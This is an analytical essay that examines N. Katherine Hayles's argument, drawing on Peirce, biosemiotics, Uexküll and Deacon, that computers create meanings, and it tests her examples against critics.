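# N. Katherine Hayles's "Can Computers Create Meanings?"

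## Hayles's argument and the theory of signs behind it

N. Katherine Hayles (born 1943) is an American scholar of literature and science. She trained in chemistry and worked as a research chemist in the 1960s, then moved to English literature. She taught literature for many years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Duke University. Her best-known book is *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), which is about cybernetics, literature and the changing idea of the human.

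In *Can Computers Create Meanings?* (2019), an essay in the humanities journal *Critical Inquiry*, Hayles argues that computers can create meanings, though she concedes that they do not understand in the sense that humans do. She rejects the view, which she finds among philosophers and even some computer scientists, that computers are "mere calculators" with no part in making meaning. She thinks this view flatters humans by leaving them as the only possessors of agency, value and cognition, and that it misdescribes societies in which machines already do much of the interpreting.

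Hayles revised the essay as chapter 2 of her book *Bacteria to AI* (2025) and changed the subtitle from "A Cyber/Bio/Semiotic Perspective" to "A Technosymbiotic Perspective". Technosymbiosis is her word for the mutual dependence of humans and their machines. The book places the argument within a wider theory of mind that covers bacteria, plants, animals, humans and some forms of AI.

The "bio/semiotic" in the old subtitle refers to biosemiotics, the study of how living things, including those without brains, produce and respond to signs. Hayles takes her account of meaning from this field but disagrees with its leading writers, who hold that only organisms can make meaning.

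### The tree in autumn

Biosemiotics builds on the work of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). In Peirce's account, signification involves three parts: a sign, such as smoke; the thing it stands for, such as fire; and the interpretant, which is roughly the understanding that somebody reaches on seeing the smoke. A sign signifies only when something interprets it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* explains.

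Hayles's example involves a tree and no people. As autumn temperatures drop, a deciduous tree withdraws sap from its branches, and its leaves turn fragile and fall. The drop in temperature is the sign, the withdrawal of sap is the interpretant, and the object is the coming winter, which is absent when the tree responds. (According to Larsen's (2026) review of *Bacteria to AI*, the tree in that 2025 book withdraws nutrients from its leaves and stores them in its roots. This is more accurate botanically and doesn't change the argument.) Hayles says that we might call this anticipation, though "obviously no such abstract conception is at work" in the tree. There are only linked changes that have reliably indicated what comes next over the history of the species.

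This may go beyond Peirce. In one definition he calls the interpretant an effect on a person. In another, which *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes, the sign creates an equivalent or more developed sign in somebody's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests treating the interpretant as a translation of the sign, and warns that the sign does not determine it "in any causal sense". But a tree withdrawing its sap isn't translating anything, and the cold causes the withdrawal if anything does.

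Hayles refers the reader to an 1867 paper by Peirce for her terms, which is an odd choice. At that stage Peirce tied signs closely to thought and was mainly interested in symbols, the conventional signs that make up language. A fall in temperature belongs with what he called indices, signs connected to their objects by some matter of fact, as a molehill is connected to a mole. He took indices seriously only later. Even as an index the cold fits only loosely, because winter does not cause the autumn cold in the way that a mole makes a molehill.

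Peirce's late work suits her argument better. Between 1906 and 1910 he divided the interpretant into three. One of these, the dynamic interpretant, is the effect a sign actually has on a given occasion. He explained another, the final interpretant, partly through the conduct to which the sign would lead any mind. He also divided the object into the thing as the interpreter currently takes it to be and the thing as it really is. Hayles works with a single object, the anticipated winter, and so gives up a distinction she could have used to explain error, such as mistaking a cold week in August for the start of winter. The definition she quotes from one of Peirce's letters mentions neither a person nor a mind. It requires only that the sign bring the interpretant into a relation to the object that corresponds to the sign's own. Her reading therefore has a basis in the texts, but it is selective,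 because she keeps Peirce's three-part structure and drops the mind he usually included in it.

### Umwelt, meaning and cognition

A tick, which has no eyes and cannot hear, waits on a branch for a mammal to pass. It drops when it smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. If it lands on something warm, it feels its way to a patch with little hair and starts to feed. Otherwise, it climbs back up. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934), in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, likened the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. He used the word *umwelt* for the world that an animal can perceive and act in, and he thought there were as many such worlds as kinds of animal.

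Hayles extends the word "umwelt" to machines. She asks what a computer can sense and respond to, which she calls its umwelt, rather than whether it understands as a person does. Uexküll, who coined the term, would have resisted this use. He wrote his book against biologists who treated animals as machines, and he told anyone who held that view to "abandon all hope of glimpsing their environments". For him, an umwelt belonged to a subject. Feiten, in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, describes umwelten as private worlds of experience that science cannot reach. Uexküll did not grant one even to plants, since they lack the organs of perception and action that such a world requires. He gave the oak a "dwelling-shell" instead. Hayles's tree would therefore have had no umwelt by his standards, although he did think that plants make use of what matters to them in their surroundings.

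Uexküll is closer to Hayles in his method than in his metaphysics. He recorded only that butyric acid has biological significance for the tick and that the tick picks it out, and he declined to ask how it smells to the tick. A researcher could apply the same method to a machine, provided that something can be significant for a machine.

Hayles adopts a definition of meaning that also centres on significance. It comes from Wendy Wheeler, a literary scholar who wrote two books on biosemiotics and culture. Hayles quotes Wheeler's claim that "meaning is always a kind of doing," and that the meaning of a sign is found in the changes it brings about. Wheeler adds that the relation between what is present and what is absent has some kind of value for the organism concerned. Without this condition, the definition would be far too broad, because every event changes something. Frost cracks a pavement,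 for example, but the crack is not what frost means to the pavement. Meaning in this behavioural sense requires a responder that benefits from its response.

The last piece is cognition, which Hayles defines as the process of "interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning" in her book *Unthought* (2017) and again in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (2018). She treats it as a spectrum, with plants near the bottom and humans, other primates and some other mammals near the top. An earlier article, *Cognitive Assemblages* (2016), starts from a similarly low threshold, the use of information to make choices within a context. In an example from *Unthought*, a glacier does not meet the threshold because it cannot choose between a shady valley and a sunny plain.

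Hayles deliberately left consciousness out of the definition. People do much without paying attention to it, such as sitting in a chair or bringing a fork to the mouth. "You do not need to be conscious to be cognitive," she told the interviewer Jesse Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*. She added that conscious life makes up perhaps five or ten per cent of the planet's biomass, so a theory of cognition that covered only conscious beings would leave out most of life. Because her definition explains cognition in terms of meaning, it cannot also explain what meaning is, so that explanation has to come from Wheeler's account.

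Hayles uses these terms to describe a cognitive assemblage, a shifting network of humans and machines through which information, interpretations and meanings pass. Her example in the 2018 essay, which began as a lecture in Dubai, is the lecture room. A listener takes notes on a tablet, drinks coffee and feels like an independent person, but the room and the city around it depend on water purification, power grids, traffic control and internet servers, all of which use computers. Hayles calls both the humans and the computers "cognizers" because they make the selections and decisions that let the network adapt. They join and leave it as circumstances change. In her view, someone who thinks that only the people in such a network interpret anything will misunderstand how it works.

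### The argument in four premises

Hayles's essay moves back and forth between physics, evolution and programming, and she does not number the steps of her argument. This section puts them in order.

1. Meaning is a response to a cue that relates the cue to something absent and has value for the responder.
2. Such a response requires neither consciousness nor a brain.
3. Life could not have arisen without autonomous, self-maintaining entities, but making meaning does not require autonomy.
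4. Computers interpret, anticipate and pursue purposes.

Therefore computers make meanings within their own umwelt.

Wheeler and the biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon, the two biosemioticians Hayles discusses most, could accept the account of meaning and the claim that it needs no brain. But they refuse to separate meaning from autonomy. Hayles calls this biologism, the mistake of applying to computers requirements that hold only for living things. The premise about computers is a claim about how machines work, and a reader could reject it and still agree with everything else.

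If meaning has to have value for the responder, the conclusion also requires that a computer have something at stake in how well it interprets and anticipates. For an organism, the stake is survival and reproduction. A computer has neither, so Hayles substitutes design and purpose, a move she calls the First Great Inversion. If the substitution fails, computers could do everything that premise 4 describes and still make no meanings.

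### Does the tree mean anything?

Hayles's argument depends on the tree, or some organism like it, really creating meaning. If the fall of its leaves is just the end of a causal chain, and calling that chain "meaning" is only a courtesy, then finding that computers do the same sort of thing would show very little.

A sceptic can accept every fact in the example and still deny that anything in it stands for winter. The temperature drops, chemical changes follow and the leaves fall. Trees that shed their leaves in time left more descendants than trees that did not, so the trait spread. Hayles writes that winter, though absent, causes changes in the leaves. Taken literally, that cannot be right, because the coming winter has not happened yet and the leaves would fall even if it never came. Past winters caused the changes by killing trees that did not shed their leaves in time.

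Uexküll saw the same difficulty in the acorn. He argued that future storms cannot shape the young oak, because a cause and its effect must occur at the same place and time. Since he rejected Darwinian biology, he had to suppose a "meaning rule" in nature that fits the oak to its weather in advance. Hayles doesn't need such a rule because she appeals to natural selection, which links today's cold to next month's frost through the tree's ancestors.

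For the biosemiotician, that history makes the link more than a causal one, because it makes error possible. A tree that sheds its leaves after a freak cold week in August has made a mistake and loses sunlight as a result, whereas a stone warmed by the sun cannot make a mistake. Describing the tree's mistake requires saying what the shedding is for and what would have been good for the tree. Hayles quotes Wheeler's remark that a biological meaning is a function, carried by material things but involving "something other than substances alone". The extra element is a relation, so even a complete chemical inventory of the sap would not include it.

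This is a good reply, though it does less than Hayles needs. She also holds that interpretation "requires at least two choices to be pertinent", since otherwise there is only a simple causal chain. A tree in a given state at a given temperature can do only one thing. It passes the test if "choices" means that it would have behaved differently in different weather. But then a thermostat passes too, since it turns on the heating when the room is cold, and a draught can make it do so when the room is warm. The difference is that nothing is good or bad for the thermostat itself, only for the people in the house. Hayles's account therefore relies almost entirely on value to avoid attributing meaning to every device with a switch. She could consistently place the thermostat at the very bottom of her spectrum, where she already puts simple programs, but that would make her conclusion about computers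 nearly trivial.

It is also unclear what the tree's response is about. It could be winter, frost, or frozen ground that cuts off the water supply. Any of these could have favoured the same habit, and nothing the tree does distinguishes between them. By contrast, a listener who hears "I saw her duck under the table", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, can ask whether "duck" is a noun or a verb and, with enough questions, settle what the speaker meant. The tree cannot ask questions, and the effect its sign produces does not lead to a better grasp of winter.

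Bacteria are a stronger case than trees. Some of them copy pieces of an attacking virus's DNA into their own and later use the copies to recognise and destroy the virus, an example from *Bacteria to AI* that Catherine Bowden describes in her review for the British Society for Literature and Science (BSLS). The bacterium keeps a record of something absent, and the record matches only one kind of intruder. Bowden finds Hayles convincing that such entities make meaning and act on it. The question "What is this about?" has a much better answer here than it had for the tree, although a sceptic can rightly say that matching DNA is chemistry, like everything else in the cell.

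The thin notion of meaning therefore names something real, a response that has a function and can fail to perform it. If one accepts that definition, premise 2 follows almost immediately, since trees and bacteria have such responses and have no brains. The serious disagreement is over premise 1. Someone who reserves the word "meaning" for what sentences and thoughts have will say that the tree has at most a forerunner of it. Many biosemioticians could accept that, because they want to know how human meaning grew out of something simpler. It is harder for Hayles to accept. The sceptic can agree with her that a computer achieves meaning "in this behavioral sense". But she also writes that the relation between sign, object and interpretant gives the interpretant its aboutness, the property of referring to something beyond itself, and the tree example does not establish that.

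## Must a thing be autonomous to make meaning?

Wheeler and Deacon think that a tree can make meaning but a computer cannot, because a tree grows and maintains itself and a computer does neither. Deacon's reasons come from *Incomplete Nature* (2012), where he tries to explain how a physical world without purposes could have produced beings that have them. Hayles adopts much of his theory but thinks he draws the wrong conclusion from it about machines.

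### From cream in coffee to a living cell

Deacon's basic idea is constraint, a limit on what a system can do. Logan (2012), in *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature*, illustrates it with the cylinder of a petrol engine. The exploding gas would push equally in all directions, but the cylinder leaves it only one way to expand, so the explosion drives the piston. This constraint makes the energy useful without adding any.

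Deacon distinguishes three kinds of process by what happens to their constraints when nothing interferes. In a homeodynamic process, constraints disappear. Cream spreads through coffee, for example, because there are vastly more ways for the two to be mixed than separate.

In a morphodynamic process, constraints appear by themselves. The storms in Jupiter's Great Red Spot keep circling within stable limits, though nothing encloses them. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) explain in *Origins of biological teleology* that a whirlpool in a draining bath forms without a wall to force the water round, because the molecules impede and reinforce one another until a circular flow emerges. Such order doesn't protect itself, however. A hurricane, for example, uses up the energy differences that started it.

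A teleodynamic process preserves constraints and links them so that each helps maintain the others. Deacon's simplest model is an imaginary virus-like particle. Inside it, chemicals speed up one another's production. They also produce molecules that lock together into a shell, much as crystals form, and the shell stops the chemicals from drifting apart. Either process alone would exhaust its materials and stop, but together they let the particle repair and copy itself. A living cell does this on a far larger scale, with its parts and the whole building each other.

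García-Valdecasas and Deacon borrow a remark from the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues that energy does work only under constraints, and that making constraints takes work. A factory makes the cylinder that constrains the energy in an engine, but a cell makes its own constraints. Deacon's case against computers depends on this difference.

### How something absent can matter

Deacon is interested in constraints because they work by exclusion. He defines a constraint, in a passage Logan quotes, as "what is not exhibited, but could have been". Hayles gives the example of a number system that allows only odd integers. The rule is not visible in any single number, only in the absence of even ones. Deacon calls such features "absential", and he thinks signs grew out of them, since a sign is also something present that points to something absent.

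Exclusion alone does not make a sign. A dam keeps a valley dry without signifying a flood. Something must also be at stake in what is absent, as it is for a living cell. García-Valdecasas and Deacon distinguish the state a process reaches by running down on its own, such as sugar fully dissolved in tea, from a target that a system reaches by working against that tendency. An organism's target is its own continued existence. Because it can fail to reach this target, events can benefit or harm it whether or not anyone is watching. Autumn cold can stand for winter to a tree because winter can kill the tree.

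The theory therefore explains where the value in Wheeler's definition of meaning comes from. But it traces that value to self-maintenance, which computers lack.

### Intermediation

Hayles introduced intermediation, her own theory of how complexity builds up, in *My Mother Was a Computer* (2005). Subatomic particles form fairly stable patterns, and these patterns become the units of a new level, atoms. Atoms form molecules in the same way, and molecules form proteins. Hayles calls each level a medium and thinks the change of medium locks in what was gained at the level below. Effects also run downwards, as when a cell alters the chemistry of its parts.

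Each level holds more information than it passes on. Particles, for instance, have only probable positions, which largely average out in an atom. The hidden detail still shows in electron tunnelling, when an electron appears beyond a barrier it lacks the energy to cross.

Hayles thinks the two accounts complete each other. Deacon explains where signs came from, which intermediation takes for granted. His dynamics explain little about computers, though, because engineers build a computer's constraints into it from the start. With computers, we need to explain how one level of signs gives rise to another, and she thinks intermediation can do that. She accepts that this could not have happened in computers if signs had not first evolved in humans.

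The two theories fit together as a history, but Hayles's combination of them doesn't explain how anything could matter to a computer. Intermediation applies to atoms as readily as to cells, and nothing is good or bad for an atom. It can therefore show that a computer has many interacting levels without showing that anything matters to the computer. Deacon's theory does include an account of mattering, but Hayles stops using it when she turns to computers.

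### The case against computers

Wheeler accepts that people can program computers to "notice" relations. In a footnote that Hayles quotes, she says that without a program that came from a human being, a computer is an "inert collection of metal, plastic and silicone". Deacon similarly calls today's computers "conduits through which people (programmers) express themselves". He sees software as somebody's intention to make a machine perform a task. In his view, computation only transfers outside constraints from one physical medium to another, whereas cognition generates its own constraints.

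When a spreadsheet adds up a column of figures, the rules of arithmetic, the program and the figures all come from people. The machine would run equally well if the figures were nonsense. Someone may lose money if the total is wrong, but the error has no consequences for the spreadsheet. Deacon even claims that "computation is in the mind of the beholder, not in the physical process", a line Logan quotes with approval.

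Wheeler also argues that no machine chooses its inputs or has a body that responds to its surroundings both consciously and nonconsciously. Even the simplest organisms choose, feel, grow and reproduce.

The most serious difficulty comes from García-Valdecasas and Deacon's comparison of a broken machine with a dead organism. Both still obey the laws of physics, but the machine's failure is a loss to the people who wanted its task done, while the organism has failed at its own primary end, staying alive. The difference would remain even if a computer wrote all its own programs, so showing that computers can go beyond their programming would not resolve the difficulty.

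### The charge of biologism

Hayles concedes that computers are not autonomous in the way organisms are, but she thinks that demanding autonomy of them is biologism. In her view, evolution has already produced humans and now continues through their partnerships with machines, so a computer does not need to keep itself going if people do that for it.

Hayles is right that dependence need not rule out meaning. Maize would die out without farmers, because its kernels stay attached to the cob, yet a maize plant still rolls up its leaves in a drought. This response is no less the plant's own because the species relies on humans. But the plant itself benefits from the response, and Hayles needs something similar to be true of the computer.

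Hayles replies to Wheeler that computers do have bodies, though differently organised ones, and that machines with sensors and actuators do choose inputs and outputs. She calls the demand for feeling, growth and reproduction arbitrary. Feeling is the weakest item on Wheeler's list. If bacteria and trees make meaning, as biosemioticians hold, it is odd to make meaning depend on feelings they may not have. Reproduction is also unnecessary, since a mule is almost always sterile and still benefits from finding water. Self-maintenance is much harder to dismiss, because in Deacon's theory it explains why an organism has anything to gain or lose.

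Much of what Deacon says about computers is aimed at the computational theory of mind, which holds that the brain works like a computer. Hayles also rejects that theory and agrees that human thought depends on having a body in a particular environment. But it doesn't follow that a computer needs the same kind of body to take part in making meaning.

Hayles also finds remarks in Deacon and Wheeler that seem to support her. Deacon says we need to think about organic and designed mechanisms quite differently. Wheeler says we should either distrust the comparison of brains with machines or "radically rethink what we understand machines to be". Hayles complains, fairly, that neither pursues the thought. But this establishes little, since the difference between organisms and machines could be why only organisms make meaning.

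### How many people would it take?

Hayles is most confident when replying to Deacon's statement that a completed computation produces nothing beyond a physical rearrangement of matter and energy in the device. She suggests that doing the cognitive work computers do would take the full-time labour of everyone on earth, then 7.4 billion people, and that humans couldn't do some of the tasks however long they worked. She thinks Deacon's statement is absurd because computers have plainly changed the world.

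The argument shows that computers have enormous effects, which nobody disputes. Steam engines had large effects too, and James Watt rated his by the number of horses they could replace, but this didn't show that an engine had a horse's appetites. Hayles might reply that computers replace mental work and engines do not. But printed tables of logarithms saved astronomers years of mental work, even though a table doesn't interpret anything. The hours a computer saves therefore can't settle whether its share of the work is itself cognitive, which is the point in dispute.

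Deacon's statement is still weak, because a cell also only rearranges matter and energy, and his whole book is about why it matters how the cell does this. His better claim, which the labour argument does not affect, is that a computer's result counts as a sum, a diagnosis or a forecast only for the people who use it.

### Whose purpose?

The argument now depends on Hayles's First Great Inversion, which replaces survival and reproduction with design and purpose. A purpose provides a standard of success. By that standard, a navigation program that sends a driver into a lake has failed, but the failure harms the driver and not the program.

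Hayles calls the results of computer systems "unquestionably teleodynamic", because the systems work towards ends that their designs make possible. But in Deacon's theory, a teleodynamic system also exists because of what its own continuation brings about, which is not true of a guided torpedo, however reliably it finds its target. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined a broader word, "teleonomy", in 1958. García-Valdecasas and Deacon explain that it covers organisms, thermostats and torpedoes, regardless of how they came to pursue their ends. The computers Hayles describes are clearly teleonomic, but she has not shown that they are teleodynamic.

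In the same passage she says these purposes "(presumably) benefit the humans interacting with them". Her main example is a vision system that guides a robot as it docks with a satellite. The robot's goal is to dock, and the larger purpose is to spare astronauts a dangerous trip outside their spacecraft. Hayles names no benefit to the robot.

Researchers had discussed this problem long before, in a 2001 issue of the journal *Semiotica* devoted to Uexküll, but Hayles's essay does not cite the two articles in it most relevant to her argument. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) considers robots that learn or evolve, and it offers better evidence for her argument than her own essay does. Such robots use signs that their designers did not fully determine and sometimes cannot interpret. In an experiment by Steels and Vogt, robots that met would turn round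 to scan the area, agree on an object such as a box, and exchange words for it. If neither had a word, they made one up. A shared vocabulary gradually spread through the group. The robots were doing more than passing on a vocabulary they had been given, because the researchers had designed the game but had not chosen the words.

However, Ziemke and Sharkey note that the robots used the words only for labelling. They make a similar point about a robot that moves towards the song of a male cricket. A female cricket follows the song to find a mate, but nobody thinks the robot does. It has no "life-task" of its own, in Uexküll's phrase, and only its designers and observers can count its arrival as a success. Learning gave these machines new signs but no interest in using them well.

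In *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, Emmeche (2001) fairly presents the case that if an umwelt requires only a loop linking sensing to action, then even simple robots have one. The objection that the loop must already contain a subject may only restate an intuition. Emmeche replies that, by the same argument, the governor of a steam engine would have an umwelt, since it senses the engine's speed and adjusts the supply of steam. He uses "umwelt" in Uexküll's sense, to mean a world of experience. Hayles does once call a robot's umwelt an "experiential horizon", but her argument doesn't require the robot to feel anything, so his doubts about robot experience don't refute it. The governor is still a problem for her, as the thermostat is, because it too serves a purpose built into its design.

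In *The Cybersemiotic Model of Communication*, Brier (2003) reports that biosemiotics treats machine processes as only "quasi-semiotic", meaning that they lack Peirce's true three-part relation. This is mostly a classification, and Brier admits that Peirce left the role of living things in signification unclear. Emmeche suspects that Peirce would have granted robots something like a mind. Peirce's theory of signs therefore does not exclude computers without the further claim that only living things have something at stake.

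### Answers open to Hayles

One answer is that the meaning belongs to the whole assemblage of people and machines. Hayles suggests this when she criticises Deacon for assuming that only an autonomous entity, and never a human and a machine together, can do what meaning requires. Her example of a tree supports this answer, because a falling leaf gains nothing from its fall but takes part in a response that benefits the tree. A computer might likewise contribute to a meaning that has value for something other than the computer.

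But an assemblage is much less unified than a tree. Hayles discusses software that searches emails and social media for intelligence analysts. The analysts may benefit while the people under surveillance lose, and it is hard to say what would be good for the assemblage as a whole. The answer also reduces the computer to a participant in making meanings. Deacon, who thinks that computers serve human intentions, could accept most of that.

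Another answer is that a designed thing can still have ends of its own. Natural selection has no intentions, yet it gave the tree functions, so it is unclear why a designer's intentions should count against a machine. The biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar comparison in 1974. According to García-Valdecasas and Deacon, he held that an organism's behaviour is directed towards ends in the way a computer program's is, except that design produced the program and selection produced the organism. They object that this view makes the organism's ends external too, and ignores the work the organism does to stay alive.

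The argument about origins is sound as far as it goes. Parents may have a child so that someone will inherit the farm, and the child can still want to be a dentist. But the child has a life that can go well or badly, while a mousetrap has only the purpose its maker gave it. If a designer's purpose is enough for meaning, a mousetrap that snaps shut on a falling twig has misread a sign. Hayles could exclude the mousetrap by requiring more flexible behaviour, but a thing can pursue an end flexibly without that end being its own. To keep this answer, she would have to weaken her definition of meaning so that a response need only fulfil the responder's function, not benefit the responder.

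Hayles could also look for machines that do have something at stake. Ziemke and Sharkey describe two electric "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built between 1948 and 1950. Bright light normally repelled them, but when their batteries ran low it attracted them and led them back to a lit hutch where they could recharge. They responded to the same light in opposite ways depending on what they needed to keep running, which is closer to what the tick does than anything a spreadsheet does. Yet a tortoise with a flat battery stops and will run again once somebody charges it, whereas a cell without energy starts to decompose. Engineers might narrow that gap by building machines that must constantly repair themselves. Hayles could then say that such machines make meanings by Deacon's own standard, but she would have given up her claim that meaning does not require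 autonomy.

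## How a computer could interpret, anticipate and be wrong

Hayles's fourth premise is that computers interpret, anticipate and pursue purposes. Her evidence that they pursue purposes is weak, because the purposes she describes belong to people. Her evidence that they interpret and anticipate is better, though the best of it is in details she mentions only briefly.

### From symbols to uncertainty

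Living things had to cope with uncertain surroundings from the start, and humans began to use abstract symbols only much later. Computers developed in the opposite order, a reversal Hayles calls the Second Great Inversion. Engineers built symbols into them at the lowest level, as 1s and 0s, and have since had to find ways for them to handle unclear or unexpected situations.

Hayles writes that life took three million years to reach symbolic abstraction, while computers needed only half a century to become flexible and adaptable. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, so her first figure is too small by a factor of more than a thousand. Three million years is roughly the age of the oldest known stone tools. The figure may not be a misprint, since she also writes in the essay's opening sentence that evolution took "a few million years" to produce humans. The correct figure makes computers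 look even faster, but the comparison means little because computers were built by engineers who already used symbols, while life evolved without such help.

### Gates, layers and faults

A logic gate takes one or two electrical signals and produces another. In Hayles's description, five volts counts as 1 and zero volts as 0. An AND gate produces 1 only if both inputs are 1. An OR gate produces 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

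These gates are enough for arithmetic. To add 1 and 1, a computer can send both digits through an AND gate, which gives 1, and through an OR gate, which also gives 1. A NOT gate turns the AND result into 0, and another AND gate combines this 0 with the 1 from the OR gate to give 0. The first AND gate's 1 and the final 0 make "10", which is two in binary.

Several layers of code sit above the gates: machine code, assembly language, the operating system, languages such as Python, and applications such as Microsoft Word. Every command must pass down through these layers to the gates, and the result must come back up. In Hayles's theory of intermediation, each layer is a medium, and she describes the exchange between layers as interpretation.

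That is too generous by Hayles's own standard. She holds that interpretation requires at least two options and the possibility of error, as when a predator chases a bird pretending to have a broken wing. A layer of code that always turns the same command into the same instructions meets neither condition.

Gates can make mistakes. If a signal that should be 5 volts fades to 4.7, the circuit treats it as 5 and restores it, but a larger drop can produce the wrong digit. Cosmic rays can also turn a stored 1 into a 0. Hayles cites an IBM study from the 1990s that suggested about one such error a month for every 256 megabytes of memory. Computers can catch many of these errors with a parity check, which adds an extra digit so that the number of 1s is always even. If a single digit flips, the number becomes odd, which reveals the error.

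Hayles concedes that faults such as a cosmic ray strike or a faded voltage don't amount to interpretation, since their causes are external and the gates remain deterministic. The point about external causes is not quite right, because a bird's feigned injury is external to the predator too. But the feigned injury works through the predator's normal way of recognising injured birds, whereas a cosmic ray damages the record, just as a blow to the head can make someone forget a word without misreading it. The faded voltage is closer to a misreading, because the circuit has to register 1 or 0 and can register the wrong one, but if that is enough for interpretation, a thermostat interprets too.

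### Recursion and randomness

Hayles therefore looks for interpretation higher up, in programs. She thinks recursion and randomness introduce contingency there, meaning that things could turn out differently. A recursive program uses its own output as its next input. If it also learns, it changes the weight it gives each input, and small early differences can lead to results that nobody predicted.

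Computers usually get their randomness from a fixed rule that starts from an arbitrary number, such as a clock reading. For example, the rule "multiply by 3, add 7 and keep the last digit" gives 8, 1, 0 if it starts from 7, and 3, 6, 5 if it starts from 2. Real generators use much longer numbers, but the same starting number always gives the same series, so programmers call it pseudorandom. The contingency comes from when somebody happens to run the program.

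A die is also unpredictable, but it doesn't interpret anything. Randomness becomes more interesting when a program selects from the results. In evolutionary programming, a program generates many variants of an algorithm, tests them against a standard and keeps the best. Often the only way to find out which variant will perform best is to run the program.

Still, the whole process runs on deterministic gates, so a program has options only in the weak sense that the tree and the thermostat do. This makes Hayles's second condition, that an interpretation can be wrong, much more important.

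### A guess about a delivery charge

Hayles traces anticipation in computers to if/then rules. She finds such a rule even in "Hello, World!", a beginner's program that displays a greeting, because the words appear only if the program completes its calculation and instructs the monitor. This is a poor example of anticipation, because a rule of the form "if A, do B" responds to A, which is already present, and need not anticipate anything.

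Her better example, which takes up only two sentences, is a program that needs a result from a subroutine, a smaller program that does part of the work. To save time, the main program assumes what the result will be and carries on. If the assumption is wrong, it goes back and redoes the calculation. Computer processors constantly do something similar, called speculative execution.

Suppose an online shop's program is working out the bill for a £40 jacket while a subroutine looks up the delivery charge. The last three deliveries cost £5 each, so the program assumes £5, gets £45, adds 20 per cent tax and reaches £54. If the subroutine returns 5, the bill is ready early. If it returns 8, the program discards its results, goes back to where it assumed £5, and gets £48 before tax and £57.60 after.

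The sign is the record of the last three charges. The object is the charge that the subroutine has not yet returned, and the interpretant is the program's decision to assume £5 and carry on. A different record would have led to a different assumption, and the assumption can be wrong.

The program is in some ways a better example than the tree in autumn. It was unclear whether the tree's response was about winter, frost or frozen ground, but the program's guess is about one number that will soon arrive. A tree that sheds its leaves in August can't compare its response with the winter that follows. The program compares 5 with 8 and corrects the bill, so its mistake counts as one even if nobody is watching. But a wrong guess wastes only the shop's time, and nothing in the calculation makes the 5 a sum of money rather than a weight in kilos.

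### Losing sight of a satellite

Hayles quotes the designers' outline of the satellite-docking system, which estimates the satellite's position from camera images, builds a symbolic description of the scene, interprets it and makes a plan. In *Cognitive Vision for Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous and Docking* (2005), Qureshi, Terzopoulos and Jasiobedzki also explain what happens when something goes wrong. Their explanation is stronger evidence for her argument than anything she quotes.

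If the cameras lose the satellite, a planning program generates possible explanations and checks them, starting with the shortest. If the sun is in front of the cameras, glare is the likely cause, and the program recommends abandoning the attempt. If the sun is behind them and the robot arm is close, the arm's shadow may be the problem, so the system waits a random interval and tries again. When no explanation fits, it assumes a camera fault and retries. The same loss of tracking can therefore indicate different causes, and the system can pick the wrong one.

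Hayles writes that the system can operate by itself in space, but Qureshi and colleagues report no test in orbit. They ran it 800 times in simulation and more than 25 times in a laboratory, with a mock-up satellite and lighting like that in space. They wrote its knowledge by hand because machine learning would have needed more examples than they could easily collect, and they worried that it is not always clear what such a system has learnt. The system therefore could not have considered that leaked fuel might be clouding the lens unless its designers had anticipated it.

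### Agents without responsibility

The platform ICITE, which serves American intelligence agencies, raises more serious ethical questions. Amazon's cloud-computing business had a $600 million contract for it, and it includes the software that searches emails and social media. Hayles takes her account from *Cloud Geographies* by the geographer Louise Amoore (2018), who argues that cloud computing makes "perceptible and actionable" what people could not otherwise observe. Amoore cites an analyst who said that "it allows us to say correlation is enough", which in Hayles's examples means enough to detain a terrorism suspect or spot insider trading.

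Hayles concludes that computers "act as ethical agents", although responsibility stays with the people who design, implement and maintain them. This is reasonable if it means that the software helps determine who gets detained, so looking only at the analyst's final decision would miss part of the cause. But a machine can be an agent in this sense without making meaning, just as a speed bump can change how people drive and delay an ambulance.

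### Stricter criteria

Hayles later made her account of cognition more demanding in *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*. To count as cognitive, an organism's behaviour must meet her five "SIRAL" criteria: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. These criteria exclude devices that run only on automatic feedback, such as the thermostat.

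Hayles tests her criteria for cognition on an experiment from 1853, in which Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put paper soaked in acid on their bellies. The frogs still tried to wipe it off with a leg, and when he cut off that leg, they used the other. Hayles finds no flexibility, anticipation or learning in this behaviour and concludes that it was not cognitive. But switching legs looks fairly flexible, which suggests the criteria are harder to apply than she admits.

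Hayles's example of bacteria also weakens her example of a tree that drops its leaves in autumn. The bacteria received the sugar lactose and then another sugar, maltose, over several generations, and they evolved to prepare for maltose as soon as they detected lactose. Hayles classes this as adaptation and not full cognition because the change was genetic, but the tree's leaf fall is genetic too. She has other evidence that plants learn, such as an experiment in which researchers repeatedly dropped mimosa plants. The plants stopped folding their leaves in response, and some still didn't fold them a month later. Even if this makes plants cognitive, it doesn't show that dropping leaves in autumn is an act of cognition.

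The docking system does fairly well by these criteria, but it does not learn. None of the five criteria requires that a response benefit the responder, so a machine could meet them all and still have nothing to gain or lose.

### Who wrote the poem?

*Evolution*, by the Swedish artists Johannes Heldén and Håkan Jonson, is a program that rewrites Heldén's poems on the screen. Hayles explains that the artists fed it his ten books of poetry to build a Markov chain, a statistical model in which each step depends only on the present state. If "falls" came after "snow" three times in the books and "melts" came after it once, such a model would give "falls" a three-quarters probability of following "snow".

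The program then creates variants of its own algorithm, keeps the one whose output best matches Heldén's style, and uses it to replace words or blank spaces in the poem. It gets its random starting numbers from sources such as the masses of distant planets and the number of cups of coffee drunk per episode of *Twin Peaks*.

Heldén told Hayles that he began by sorting the new words into "me" and "not me". Later he felt that the program, at its best, produced ideas that would not have occurred to him, which made him "joyous". Hayles sees the work as a cognitive assemblage in which the computer is a co-creator, though she admits that the program cannot recognise an idea as an idea.

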